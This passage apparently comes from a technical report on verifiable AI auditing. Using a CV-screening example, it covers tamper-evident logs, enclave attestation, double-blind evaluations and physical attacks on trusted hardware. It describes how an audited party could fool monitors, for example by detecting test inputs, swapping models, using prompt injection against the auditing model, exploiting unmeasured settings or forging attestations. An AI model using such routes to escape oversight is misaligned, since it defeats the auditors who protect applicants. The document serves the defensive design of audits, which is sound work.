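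The logs have also broken down, mostly by accident. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, of which 16 put the log permanently out of use. He attributes only one to a security breach. In six cases, a log issued a receipt for a certificate but never added the certificate to its tree. Ayer blames a corrupted database for one and links the other five to software that issued receipts first and updated the tree later. He advises that logs issue no receipt until they have signed and stored a new root.

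In June 2021 a single bit flipped in a log called Yeti 2022, probably because of faulty hardware or a cosmic ray, and made the hash of one of its more than 65 million entries wrong. The operator, DigiCert, had already signed a root that included the wrong hash. It could not sign a corrected root for the same number of entries without appearing to keep two versions of the log, and nobody can construct a certificate that matches a given wrong hash. Browser makers stopped relying on the log, but no websites were affected because every certificate had receipts from other logs.

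A CV provider with one log would have no such backup. It could send every record to two logs run by different companies and start new logs each month, so that one fault could not ruin a year's evidence. It would still need a rule, agreed in advance, for what a monitor should conclude from a damaged log. In *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, O'Brien (2020) explains that Google's Chrome browser treats nearly all log failures as deliberate because it cannot tell accidents from deliberate misbehaviour. Browsers can do this because they have spare logs. A regulator that applied the same rule would sometimes fine a company for an accident, such as a flipped bit.

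Someone also has to check the logs. From February 2024 to August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an address belonging to the internet company Cloudflare. All twelve appeared in public logs. Cloudflare sells alerts for this problem, yet it learned of the certificates only in September 2025, from outsiders. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), its system did not send alerts for numerical addresses, and the company had not turned on alerts for all of its domain names because it had so many certificates to review. It found no evidence of misuse. Few rejected applicants will check a CV log more diligently than Cloudflare checked the certificate logs, so an organisation would need to check it on their behalf.

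### When a record counts as saved

Ayer's advice about receipts also applies to AI systems. When software saves a record, the operating system usually holds it in memory briefly before writing it to disk. If the machine crashes in that interval, the applicant has a rejection that is missing from the log. Before Beshane's prototype releases a decision, it signs a receipt with a durability field, which is true only if the operating system has confirmed that the record is on the disk.

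Waiting for that confirmation cut the prototype's rate from 27,193 requests a second to about 242, and raised the typical delay per request from 0.14 milliseconds to 16. Adding more workers did not help, because the software writes records one at a time to keep them in order. The slowdown would matter for a busy chatbot but not for the CV system, which takes a few seconds to score each CV. At 242 a second, the prototype could save a year's 100,000 decisions in about seven minutes.

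Beshane rebuilt the system after an earlier paper reported performance that the released prototype did not reproduce. According to the new paper, the provider can still leave out records before it signs a batch, restore an older but valid copy of the log, or sign two versions, unless an outside witness is watching.

Other AI logs have similarly low overhead. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 0.05 milliseconds and 512 bytes per event, at which size the CV system's log would grow by about 51 megabytes a year. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, describes PunkGo, a program that records each action an AI agent takes on someone's own computer. It takes about 1 millisecond per action and handles about 400 actions a second. Zhang warns that anyone with full control of the machine could stop the program and rebuild the tree, so its roots also need to be stored elsewhere. Speed is a problem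 mainly for logs that record everything a server does. Zhao, Hoang and Shoaib (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, report that earlier systems lost a great deal of data under heavy load, and that their own design improved performance 10 to 25 times in those conditions.

### Stolen keys

On 2 May 2020, attackers broke into the DigiCert server that held the signing key for one of its certificate logs. DigiCert's Jeremy Rowley wrote in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* (2020) that the intruders did not seem to realise they had access to the key. They could have used it to sign receipts for certificates that were never in the log. Chrome retired the log, and existing certificates kept working because each had a receipt from at least one other log.

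Someone who steals the CV provider's key can sign false records from then on, but cannot change older ones without contradicting roots that witnesses countersigned with their own keys. Frequent countersigning therefore limits the damage. It also makes it harder for a dishonest provider to blame a thief for its own records. If the provider claims that a thief forged the warehouse applicant's record, but witnesses countersigned a root containing it a month before the alleged theft, the claim fails.

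Monitors can make the simpler mistake of trusting a public key supplied with the log. A forger who replaces the log can sign the replacement with a new key and put the matching public key beside the signature, which will then pass verification. Beshane's verifier therefore accepts only a public key that the auditor has obtained separately.

These measures do not protect against an employee who legitimately holds the signing key. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that such a person can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it.

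### Erasing personal data

Removing an entry from a Merkle tree changes the root, so a provider that may have to erase an applicant's data usually keeps that data out of the tree. It stores the CV, the score and a long random number in an ordinary database, and puts only their combined hash in the log. To erase the applicant's data, it deletes the database entry. The hash remains, but nobody can work back from it to the person without the random number.

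Cryptographer Filippo Valsorda handles the problem another way in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, which describes a public directory of encryption keys listed by email address. Outsiders could easily guess the addresses behind ordinary hashes, so his log uses a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the operator can compute but anyone can check. When a user asks for deletion, the operator stops giving out the value for that address, and outsiders can no longer tell which entries were that user's.

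A third approach is to encrypt each record under its own key and destroy that key to make the record unreadable. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that their software derives the keys for a batch of records from one batch key, so anyone who keeps the batch key can recreate a deleted key. The provider must also destroy or replace the batch key. The researchers do not claim that destroying the keys satisfies EU data protection law, which may also cover details left in the log, such as times.

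Every form of erasure also gives a dishonest provider an excuse for missing records. If the auditor asks for record 48,213 and finds only a hash, the provider can say that the applicant requested deletion. The provider could reduce suspicion by logging every erasure request as a new entry, without the applicant's name. The auditor could then count the requests and investigate if, for example, the missing records were nearly all rejections.

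### What an intact log leaves open

A log that nobody has tampered with can still lack the facts needed to settle a legal question. Suppose the applicant complains that no human could have stopped the rejection. The log shows that the system rejected the CV at 14:03:07 and that recruiter 17 opened the file at 14:03:09. It doesn't show whether the recruiter had the authority to reverse the decision, or whether the rejection email had already gone out.

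Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can settle a legal question only if it contains both a label that connects the event to the legal category and the relationship on which the answer depends. To establish that a decision was properly reviewed, for example, the record must use a label such as "review with power to override" instead of "file opened", and must show that the review came before the decision took effect. Janssen applies the same test to whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether an information barrier held, and whether someone's delegated authority was valid when they used it.

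The argument is close to true by definition, since no one can establish a fact from a record that neither contains nor implies it. Janssen accepts that it would be trivial if the logs companies already keep had these labels and relationships. A planned experiment would give expert panels either bare logs or richer records and compare their answers, but the July 2026 version reports no results. The argument can still help a provider decide which fields to log, which Article 12 of the AI Act largely leaves open for hiring systems. The argument covers only yes-or-no findings about particular events. Whether the CV system discriminates across 100,000 applicants is a statistical question, and the monitor needs group data to answer it, which the log may not contain.

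Even a well-labelled record can be false, and witnesses countersign a root without checking whether its records are true. PunkGo likewise checks the format of an agent's report of its own action, but not whether the report is true.

An event can also go unlogged. *Mandato* promises that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can only mean that no entry has gone missing since the software wrote it. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals because their recorder cannot capture an action that bypasses it. They suggest running the software that handles each action inside sealed hardware, which would make the recorder harder to bypass. Gaps also occur when nobody is cheating. In ten test scenarios, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system recorded every model call it was supposed to, but only about 65% of the types of evidence that the scenarios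 required. If an early filter in the CV system discards 4,000 of 100,000 applicants before the logging software runs, the log will contain only 96,000 records, and every proof about them will still be valid.

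## Running an audit inside trusted hardware

The log entry for the rejected warehouse applicant may read "model 4.1", but neither witnesses nor a published hash can show that the server loaded that model before scoring the CV. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can supply this evidence. It is a sealed region of a processor whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter, and the chip can sign a statement identifying the software inside.

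Chip makers designed enclaves largely for companies that rent computers from a cloud firm and do not want its staff to read their data. Enclaves keep data secret and provide proof of which program is running. An audit needs both protections too, but against the audited party, which often runs the computer.

### From a chip's key to a signed report

Suppose the provider runs its CV-scoring program in an enclave, and a monitor wants to know which program it is. The procedure is much the same on chips from Intel and AMD, the two main makers of server processors. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, and Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describe it in these steps:

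1. The maker burns secret numbers into each chip during manufacture. The chip derives a private key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. An administrator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data. The key disappears when the enclave stops.
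3. Each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the scoring program. The chip combines these hashes into one value, the measurement.
4. The software in the enclave creates its own pair of keys.
5. The monitor sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The chip puts the measurement, the enclave's public key and the nonce into a report and signs it. This signed report is the attestation.
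6. The monitor checks the signature against the maker's certificate, looks for its own nonce, rejects outdated firmware and compares the measurement with the value it expects. Only then does it send any data, encrypted with the enclave's public key.

The measurement works like the hash chain in a log. In simplified form,

new measurement = H(old measurement ‖ hash of the next layer),

so a change to one line of the scoring program, or to the order in which the layers load, changes the final value.

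The nonce prevents replay. Without it, the provider could save a report from Monday, when the enclave held the expected program, and show it to the monitor on Friday, when the machine runs something else. A provider with two machines could still pass the nonce to an enclave running the expected program, return the signed report and process the CVs on the other machine. The public key in the report prevents this, because only software inside that enclave can decrypt what the monitor sends.

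The monitor also needs to know which software produces the expected measurement. If the provider publishes its source code, the monitor can build the program and compute the value. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same file. Many builds are not, for instance because the build software writes the date into the file. If the build is reproducible, others can do this check for the monitor, and one honest person who gets a different value is enough to expose a substituted program. The model can stay secret, since the program can load it later as data and report only its hash.

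### What attestation proves

If all the checks pass, the monitor knows that a chip certified by its maker had loaded software with a particular measurement, and that the monitor's messages reach only that software. The program can also put the hashes of a CV and its score into the report, so the monitor knows that this program returned that score for that CV. The monitor no longer has to rely on the provider's word, but it still has to trust the chip's design and the maker's handling of its keys.

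An attestation describes software at the moment it loads. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave with remote login left on, which lets an administrator change the code after the chip has signed the report. Enclave software therefore has to leave out remote login and any other feature that would let someone alter it or copy data out.

The measurement may also miss data that affects the program's results. Suppose the scoring program reads its cut-off from a settings file that it loads after the chip has finished measuring. The provider could raise the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.70 for some vacancies without changing the measurement. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits stressed this kind of gap when it audited WhatsApp's design for private AI processing. Settings, environment variables and startup options can all create it. Gloria Z thinks this may be the most likely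 way for attestation to fail, since a cheat doesn't have to break the hash or the chip.

Even a complete measurement does not show that the code is adequate. A public, reproducible program that garbles two-column CVs will produce a valid attestation for every wrong score. The monitor, or someone it trusts, has to read and test the code.

Attestation also does not show that the inputs are true. If a script deletes a line from an applicant's CV before the enclave receives it, the chip will still sign a report linking the altered text to a low score. An applicant who kept the original file could hash it and find the mismatch, but only if the program hashed the file itself and not the text a parser extracted from it. A report on one enclave also does not show what else ran, since the machine's owner can start a second enclave on the same machine with different software.

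### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, a design from the University of Cambridge, use enclaves to tie an audit result to one model and then to tie that model to the answers people receive. Beforehand, the auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and the test data. For the CV system, these would be a program that computes selection rates and a set of test CVs. The provider sees neither. The protocol then runs as follows:

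1. A fresh enclave starts from a public software image, creates a pair of keys and publishes an attestation that contains the public key.
2. The provider checks the attestation and sends its model, encrypted for that enclave. The auditor makes the same check and sends the encrypted audit code and data.
3. The enclave decrypts both and runs the audit in a sandbox, a compartment that keeps the model and the audit code from interfering with the rest of the software. It releases one aggregate result, such as a selection ratio of 0.84.
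4. The chip signs a report that binds the hashes of the model, the audit code and the data to this result. The enclave publishes the report in a public log and shuts down.
5. When the employer starts using the product, a second enclave fetches the audit record from the log and includes it in its own attestation. The provider loads its model, and the enclave shuts down if the hash differs from the audited one.
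6. The employer's software checks the attestation, sends a CV in encrypted form and receives the score. With the score comes a signed report that links the model, the CV, the score and the audit result.

The paper's pseudocode for step 4 signs only the hashes of the model and the audit, although Schnabl and colleagues write that the signature also covers the result. A real implementation would have to sign the result too, since otherwise someone could publish a different score beside a genuine signature. The researchers acknowledge that their listings omit other details, such as replay protection.

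Steps 5 and 6 address a weakness of audits by query, where the provider can pass with one model and deploy another. The enclave also hides the test CVs from the provider with less computation than encrypted calculation on every layer of a model would need. A provider could still train its model to detect CVs that look invented and treat them more fairly, much as Volkswagen's software detected the emissions test. The hash would still match, because the audited and deployed models would be the same. Test CVs therefore need to look like real applications, even inside an enclave.

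#### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, a service of Amazon's cloud business AWS. The enclaves ran on ordinary processors with limited memory and no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs large AI models. The team used Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested multiple-choice knowledge, summaries of news articles and toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same benchmarks without an enclave on two ordinary machines, and on a GPU with the model at 16 bits per parameter.

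| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to a reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

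The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, as the first two columns show, but roughly doubled the price because the team had to rent a larger machine. The enclave's lack of a GPU accounts for most of the gap between it and the GPU run. The paper puts the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio matches the ordinary four-core machine ($2.61 against $0.12). The enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as the GPU.

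If the CV screener were a model of this kind and each CV took 1,000 tokens, an audit with 1,000 test CVs would need a million tokens. The enclave would take a little over six days and cost $58, while the GPU would take 83 minutes and cost $1.20. An auditor could accept the enclave's time and cost for a yearly test. Scoring all 100,000 applicants in the enclave, as steps 5 and 6 require, would take one machine more than 20 months.

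The lower scores in the enclave come mainly from the compression. The toxicity figures hardly differ, at 12 and 13 toxic replies to 500 prompts (2.4% and 2.6%), but the 7.5-point gap in accuracy is probably more than chance. The audit result therefore describes the compressed model, while customers may use the full one. The protocol has an optional first stage in which an enclave does the compression and the chip signs the hashes of both versions. That proves that one version came from the other, but not that both score applicants alike. A CV that scores 0.51 on the full model could easily score 0.49 on the compressed one and fall below the cut-off.

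### The cost on current GPUs

Newer GPUs also have a sealed mode. The processor and the GPU encrypt the data passing between them, and the GPU supplies its own attestation, which the monitor can check along with the processor's. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a production system on such GPUs might cost about five times as much as ordinary computing. Measurements from 2026 show a far lower cost for the sealed mode, though the figures vary.

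Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two open language models on a single Nvidia H100 GPU with the sealed mode on and off. At a fixed request rate, sealed mode increased the average wait for the first word by 21.8% for the smaller model and 27.8% for the larger. The paper reports gaps in total output of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a share of output in sealed mode. Measured against normal operation, output fell by about 15% and 17%. The researchers, who work at Mozilla's Anonym, advise setting aside 15% to 25% extra capacity on similar machines.

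Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a much smaller slowdown on the later B200 chip. A well-configured system lost 1% to 3% of its speed, while standard software without adjustments lost 30% to 40%. Training a model across eight GPUs slowed by 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have a reason to prefer low figures. However, they changed only the sealed mode between paired runs on the same machine, and they explain what causes the slowdown.

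Most of the slowdown in the GPU's sealed mode comes from communication. The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at full speed, but every instruction from the processor to the GPU passes through an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a simulated language model that needed about 181 instructions for each step of text generation, the sealed mode made each step 2.41 times as long. Bundling the instructions into one reduced the factor to 1.04. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) also traces the slowdown on this generation of chips to the channel, which handles traffic one item at a time, rather than to encryption.

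Either slowdown would be manageable for the CV system. If screening 100,000 applicants takes 83 hours of computing a year, it would take about 100 hours with the H100 slowdown and about 86 with the smallest B200 slowdown. Neither study tested whether the protection holds. Asad and Grunseid assume it does, and Wang and colleagues ran their machine without Secure Boot, which checks the software that loads at start-up.

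### Secret questions and a secret model

Two organisations have to agree on an audit before an enclave can run it, and reaching agreement takes longer than the computation. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for working with other people's private data, tried the whole process with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Neither side risked anything confidential, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's secret tests.

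Each side first published a mock version of its material, in the same format but with invented contents, so that a researcher could write the evaluation code without seeing the real material. Both sides then read the code, checked the enclave's attestation and approved the run. The model and the questions went through encrypted channels to an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The researcher received the result, and the enclave shut down.

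The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, but moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Real evaluations would need far more code and probably several lawyers. Participants asked for something as simple as the padlock that a browser shows for a secure website. Anthropic also did not need to keep the model's design secret in this trial, since the design of GPT-2 is public. OpenMined had yet to work out how an evaluator could test a model whose design was secret.

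A trial with real secrets followed two years later, in August 2026, when Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had tested its model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unpublished prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's parameters, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. A company that has seen the prompts can train on them, even by accident. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the aim to keeping students from seeing an exam in advance.

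Both sides may also want to hide parts of their code, which makes it hard for the other side to approve a run. *Double Blind Evals*, by Trask and colleagues, proposes letting each side do so if the enclave's software confirms that the hidden code uses only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The Gemini test could not fully follow this rule. Some of Google's software relied on secret components that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI agreed to proceed without inspecting everything. Google's own service checked the chip's report, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system and get the same file because the build uses private signing keys.

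The test protected the questions better than it prevented Google from substituting another model. The published procedure has no step that compares the parameters in the enclave with those that answer Google's customers, as steps 5 and 6 of Attestable Audits would. Nothing suggests that Google used a different model, but a CV-screening provider with more to gain could submit a fairer model than the one its customers use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that audits able to rule out serious deception by the company were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The Gemini test has not changed that, but it shows that a large AI company will put a commercial model into an enclave for outsiders to test.

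### Proving that a safeguard ran

Enclaves can also check a system continuously while it is in use. Many companies advertise a guardrail, a filter on what an AI system receives and produces, but users cannot see whether it is switched on. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, put a public guardrail in an enclave and route an AI agent's messages through it. The chip measures the guardrail program before the program loads the developer's private agent as data. For each answer, the chip can sign a report containing the measurement and a hash of the question and answer. The user checks the report against the published code.

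To test the checks, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a random byte of the signed report 100 times, and the answer 100 times. Verification caught every change. Tasks took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave. The paper gives the average as 34%, though its four measurements average about 30%. Signing a report took another tenth of a second, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a typical machine that could run the agent without an enclave, mainly because the guardrail and a whole operating system had to fit in the enclave's memory.

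Tests with simulated tampering show that the software compares the right values, but a dishonest developer would try to fool the guardrail instead. One of the two guardrails in the study, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content, so nearly half of the harmful messages would come with a genuine proof. Because the guardrail is public, a developer can also test harmful messages against it in private until one gets through. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their method as proof of safety.

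The guardrail's model, Llama Guard, also ran outside the enclave. The program inside sent each text to it through an outside company's service and received a verdict. The attestation proves that the program sent the request, but the user has to trust the company to have run the right model. For the CV system, a guardrail might be a public program that removes names and photographs before the model scores a CV. This program is small enough to run entirely in the enclave, and the employer could demand a signed report with every score. At a tenth of a second each, 100,000 reports a year would take less than three hours. The scoring model might still infer an applicant's sex from a line about captaining a women's football team.

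### An auditor in a box

Programs like these apply fixed rules or compute figures, but some audit questions require judgment. Suppose an auditor suspects that recruiters reject applicants for being pregnant and write this in their notes. The provider will not hand over 100,000 notes full of personal data, and a search for the word "pregnant" would miss a remark such as "won't be around after March". In a 2026 design called an auditor in a box, a language model inside an enclave reads the notes and releases only an answer in a form that the auditor and provider have agreed on.

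The auditor and the audited party first write a plan that lists the data each will supply, every step of the computation and exactly what it will output. Each step is either an ordinary program or a fixed prompt to a named open model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Both sides sign the plan, check the enclave's attestation and send their data encrypted. An open-source prototype already runs such plans from start to finish.

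The final step can be a simple program that releases only a yes or no, whatever the model has written. Each run then reveals at most one bit, so weekly runs reveal at most 52 bits a year. The provider also agrees to the form of the answer before it knows the answer, so it cannot edit an unwelcome finding, as AI companies have tried to do with evaluators' reports. It can still refuse to sign, or bargain over the prompt's wording. "Does the note mention pregnancy?" and "Did pregnancy cause the rejection?" would give different results, and a "yes" alone leaves the auditor with no reasoning to examine.

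#### Appeals

The model will sometimes be wrong. It might, for example, flag a note about a midwife's work with pregnant patients as discrimination. After a flag, the provider has a fixed time to appeal by adding context, such as the text of the vacancy, or proposing a further question, such as whether the note describes the applicant or the applicant's patients. The enclave evaluates the appeal under prompts that both sides have signed, which stops the provider from using it to slip data out or the auditor from using it to widen the search. A public log that only allows additions records every appeal and whether it succeeded. An honest provider's record would show an occasional correction, while a provider that kept rewording its evidence until the model accepted it would have many failed appeals on record.

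The designers would set the model to flag too much rather than too little, because they argue that a wrongly flagged party will always have evidence that clears it and a guilty party will not. Both claims are too strong. An honest provider may have deleted the vacancy text, and a dishonest one can invent it because the enclave cannot verify it. Frequent flags also burden the provider, which would have to prepare 1,000 appeals if the model wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 notes. And appeals correct only wrongful flags, because nobody appeals when the model misses a discriminatory note that the auditor never sees.

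If the audit uses an open model, both sides can inspect it. However, the provider can also experiment on its own copy to find a sentence that makes the model ignore a note's contents, then add that sentence to the notes, a trick known as prompt injection. A secret model would be harder to fool, but the provider might suspect that it was passing information to the auditor, for instance by raising a false alarm as a signal. Taking a majority vote among several models from different suppliers would make both kinds of cheating harder.

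The provider could also withhold the worst notes. To guard against this, the design lets an evaluator with inside access connect the box directly to the company's systems and return regularly to check that the connection still works.

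## When the audited party owns the trusted hardware

Every enclave is in a building that somebody controls. In the Gemini test, Google owned the machine and was also the company under test, an arrangement that chip makers did not design enclaves for.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's enclaves, describes two roles for a cloud company. As operator, the company runs the software that starts and schedules its customers' programs. Enclaves are designed to withstand hostile operator software, which can stop an enclave but cannot read its memory or change it unnoticed. As physical host, the company owns the server, and the design relies on it not to tamper with a running machine.

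A cloud customer can usually accept the risk that the cloud company's staff will open a server and break its enclave. A large cloud company has little to gain from one customer's secrets and would lose a lot of business if customers found out. But if the provider of a CV-screening system keeps the enclave in its own server room, it gains directly from a false report and can work on the machine for months. If it broke the enclave, it could read the monitor's secret test CVs and sign reports that name the audited model while a different model screens applicants.

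Specialists disagree about whether enclaves should withstand physical attacks by the hardware's owner. Asad and colleagues think recent attacks of this kind confirm that AMD was right to leave them out of its design. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier disagrees in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025), arguing that customers expect enclaves to withstand physical access. Customers have some reason to expect this. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which describes a system that processes users' messages in enclaves, cites an industry definition of an enclave. It lists "the infrastructure owner, or anyone else with physical access to the hardware" among the parties an enclave should keep out. Whoever is right, a monitor's designers have to plan for physical access when the audited party has it.

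### The chip maker's root key

A monitor accepts a report because a chain of signatures connects the report to the chip maker. AMD uses its root key only to sign one intermediate key for each family of processors. The intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip, and the chip signs the report. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can issue those certificates can certify a key that never belonged to a chip and use it to sign a report about any software. Asad and colleagues describe this arrangement as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.

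A government might be able to force a chip maker to help it, which a maker of hiring software could not do. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, discusses national security letters, which are US government demands for records that forbid the recipient to mention them. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The essay speculates that such a letter could compel Intel or AMD to disclose chip keys, which the companies almost certainly keep, but no public case supports this.

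An attacker may also get the keys without the maker's help. Asad and colleagues report that researchers used software alone to extract the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, and could then forge reports claiming any firmware version. AMD patched the flaw that gave the researchers access. Requiring a minimum firmware version doesn't protect against a chip whose secret has already leaked, because the forger can claim the newest version. A monitor therefore has to refuse that chip altogether.

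### What physical access now costs

Since December 2024, researchers have published at least five attacks that need some physical access to a server. In the table, DDR4 is the older generation of server memory and DDR5 is the newer one. SGX is Intel's enclave for single programs, and TDX is its enclave for whole virtual machines.

| Attack | Guarantee it removed | Products affected | Equipment | Makers' response |
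|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | That a report describes a genuine, unaltered enclave | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | AMD rated it medium severity and added a check at start-up |
| WireTap, September 2025 | That only a genuine chip can sign a report | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel calls it out of scope |
| Battering RAM, October 2025 | That enclave memory stays secret and unaltered | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | Both call it out of scope |
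| TEE.fail, October 2025 | That only a genuine chip can sign a report, and that enclave memory stays secret | Newer Intel, AMD and Nvidia products, with DDR5 | About $1,000 | Intel and AMD call it out of scope |
| DDRop, September 2026 | On Intel TDX, all of these guarantees; less on AMD | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $200 | Both call it out of scope |

BadRAM got only a medium rating because of the access it requires, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. An outsider would struggle to get that access, but an audited party that owns the server already has it. The owner also has the access needed for Battering RAM, which The Hacker News (2025) described as a threat to customers of public clouds.

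The WireTap team used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on enclaves, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. The TEE.fail team forged an Intel report with nonsense in place of a measurement, and it passed Intel's check at the highest trust level. The Ritual engineer found that every network that responded publicly to these attacks either already restricted who could join or began doing so. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that criminals had used the TEE.fail attack.

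Intel and AMD have mostly declined to fix these problems. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack reaches the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, and repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer about Battering RAM. AMD did respond to BadRAM by adding a memory check at start-up, and the chip now includes the result in its reports. In December 2025 it also released a fix for another flaw that needs physical access, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls that flaw out of scope too.

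A software update cannot fix the weaknesses behind the newer attacks. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that no simple patch is feasible. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the memory encryption built into the processor, which only new hardware can change. An earlier line of Intel consumer chips had a feature that resisted this type of attack, but Intel dropped it, partly because it slowed the chips down. Sakurai does not expect a robust fix soon.

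GPUs are another weak point. Meta acknowledges in its white paper that the Nvidia H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the links between GPUs, and relies partly on the difficulty of tapping such fast connections. An outsider with a few minutes in the server room would probably fail to tap them, but the owner has more time to try.

If the CV provider runs the enclave in its own building, a signed report is only somewhat better evidence than the provider's word. The provider could fake one with a skilled engineer, about $1,000 of equipment and, by the Ritual engineer's estimate, around 15 minutes with the server.

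### Settings that the measurement leaves out

An owner may not need to open the server if it can exploit a gap in the measurement. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) describes such gaps in the enclaves that process WhatsApp messages. It lists 28 issues from 12 weeks of work, eight of them high severity.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes two of the gaps. The enclave read a settings file after the chip had measured it, so a malicious Meta employee could have used the file to load extra code into the enclave. The host machine also supplied the tables describing the available hardware, and false tables could have given the host access to protected memory. In both cases the chip would still have signed a valid report. Meta now restricts what the settings file may contain, and a new start-up program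 checks the tables, so that tampering with them changes the measurement.

Other flaws were in how the app checked reports. It accepted the patch level the firmware reported without checking it against AMD's certificate, so outdated firmware could pass as current. The reports also lacked a nonce, so someone who broke into one enclave once could have replayed its report indefinitely from any server in the world.

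Meta fixed 16 of the issues before launch and partly fixed four. It deliberately left the other eight, all of low or informational severity. Meta wanted the system to work and paid outsiders to attack it, but the first version still had these flaws. A CV provider could deliberately leave a flaw in and call it an oversight if the monitor found it.

The CV system would be harder to measure completely than a message summariser, because one fixed measurement cannot include the job requirements and cut-off that each employer sets for each vacancy. The enclave would have to put those settings in the signed report for every score, so the warehouse applicant's report would show the cut-off of 0.50 as well as the score of 0.38. A monitor could then check whether the provider applied a different cut-off to anyone else who applied for the same job.

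### Software that nobody outside can rebuild

To find out which code produces a measurement, the monitor needs a reproducible build. Dates written into the file can make two builds of the same code differ, and so can the hundreds of outside components that a build typically uses. If the build software fetches the latest version of a library, a build in May can differ from one in March even though the provider has not changed a line of code. Engineers prevent this by specifying every component, including the build tools, by its hash.

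Large companies have not managed this consistently. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility remained difficult. The Ritual engineer reports that Google publishes the finished start-up software for its enclaves and signs the software's measurement, but does not publish the source code and builds the software with internal tools. Microsoft published the source of its equivalent software, but outsiders cannot confirm that the running version comes from that source.

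Gloria Z describes a common substitute, in which a separate build service, such as GitHub's, signs a statement of which source code it used to build which file. The monitor then has to trust the build service. For the CV system, it may be better for the provider to show the monitor its source code under a confidentiality agreement. The monitor can then build the program in its own office and compare measurements, and the provider doesn't have to publish anything.

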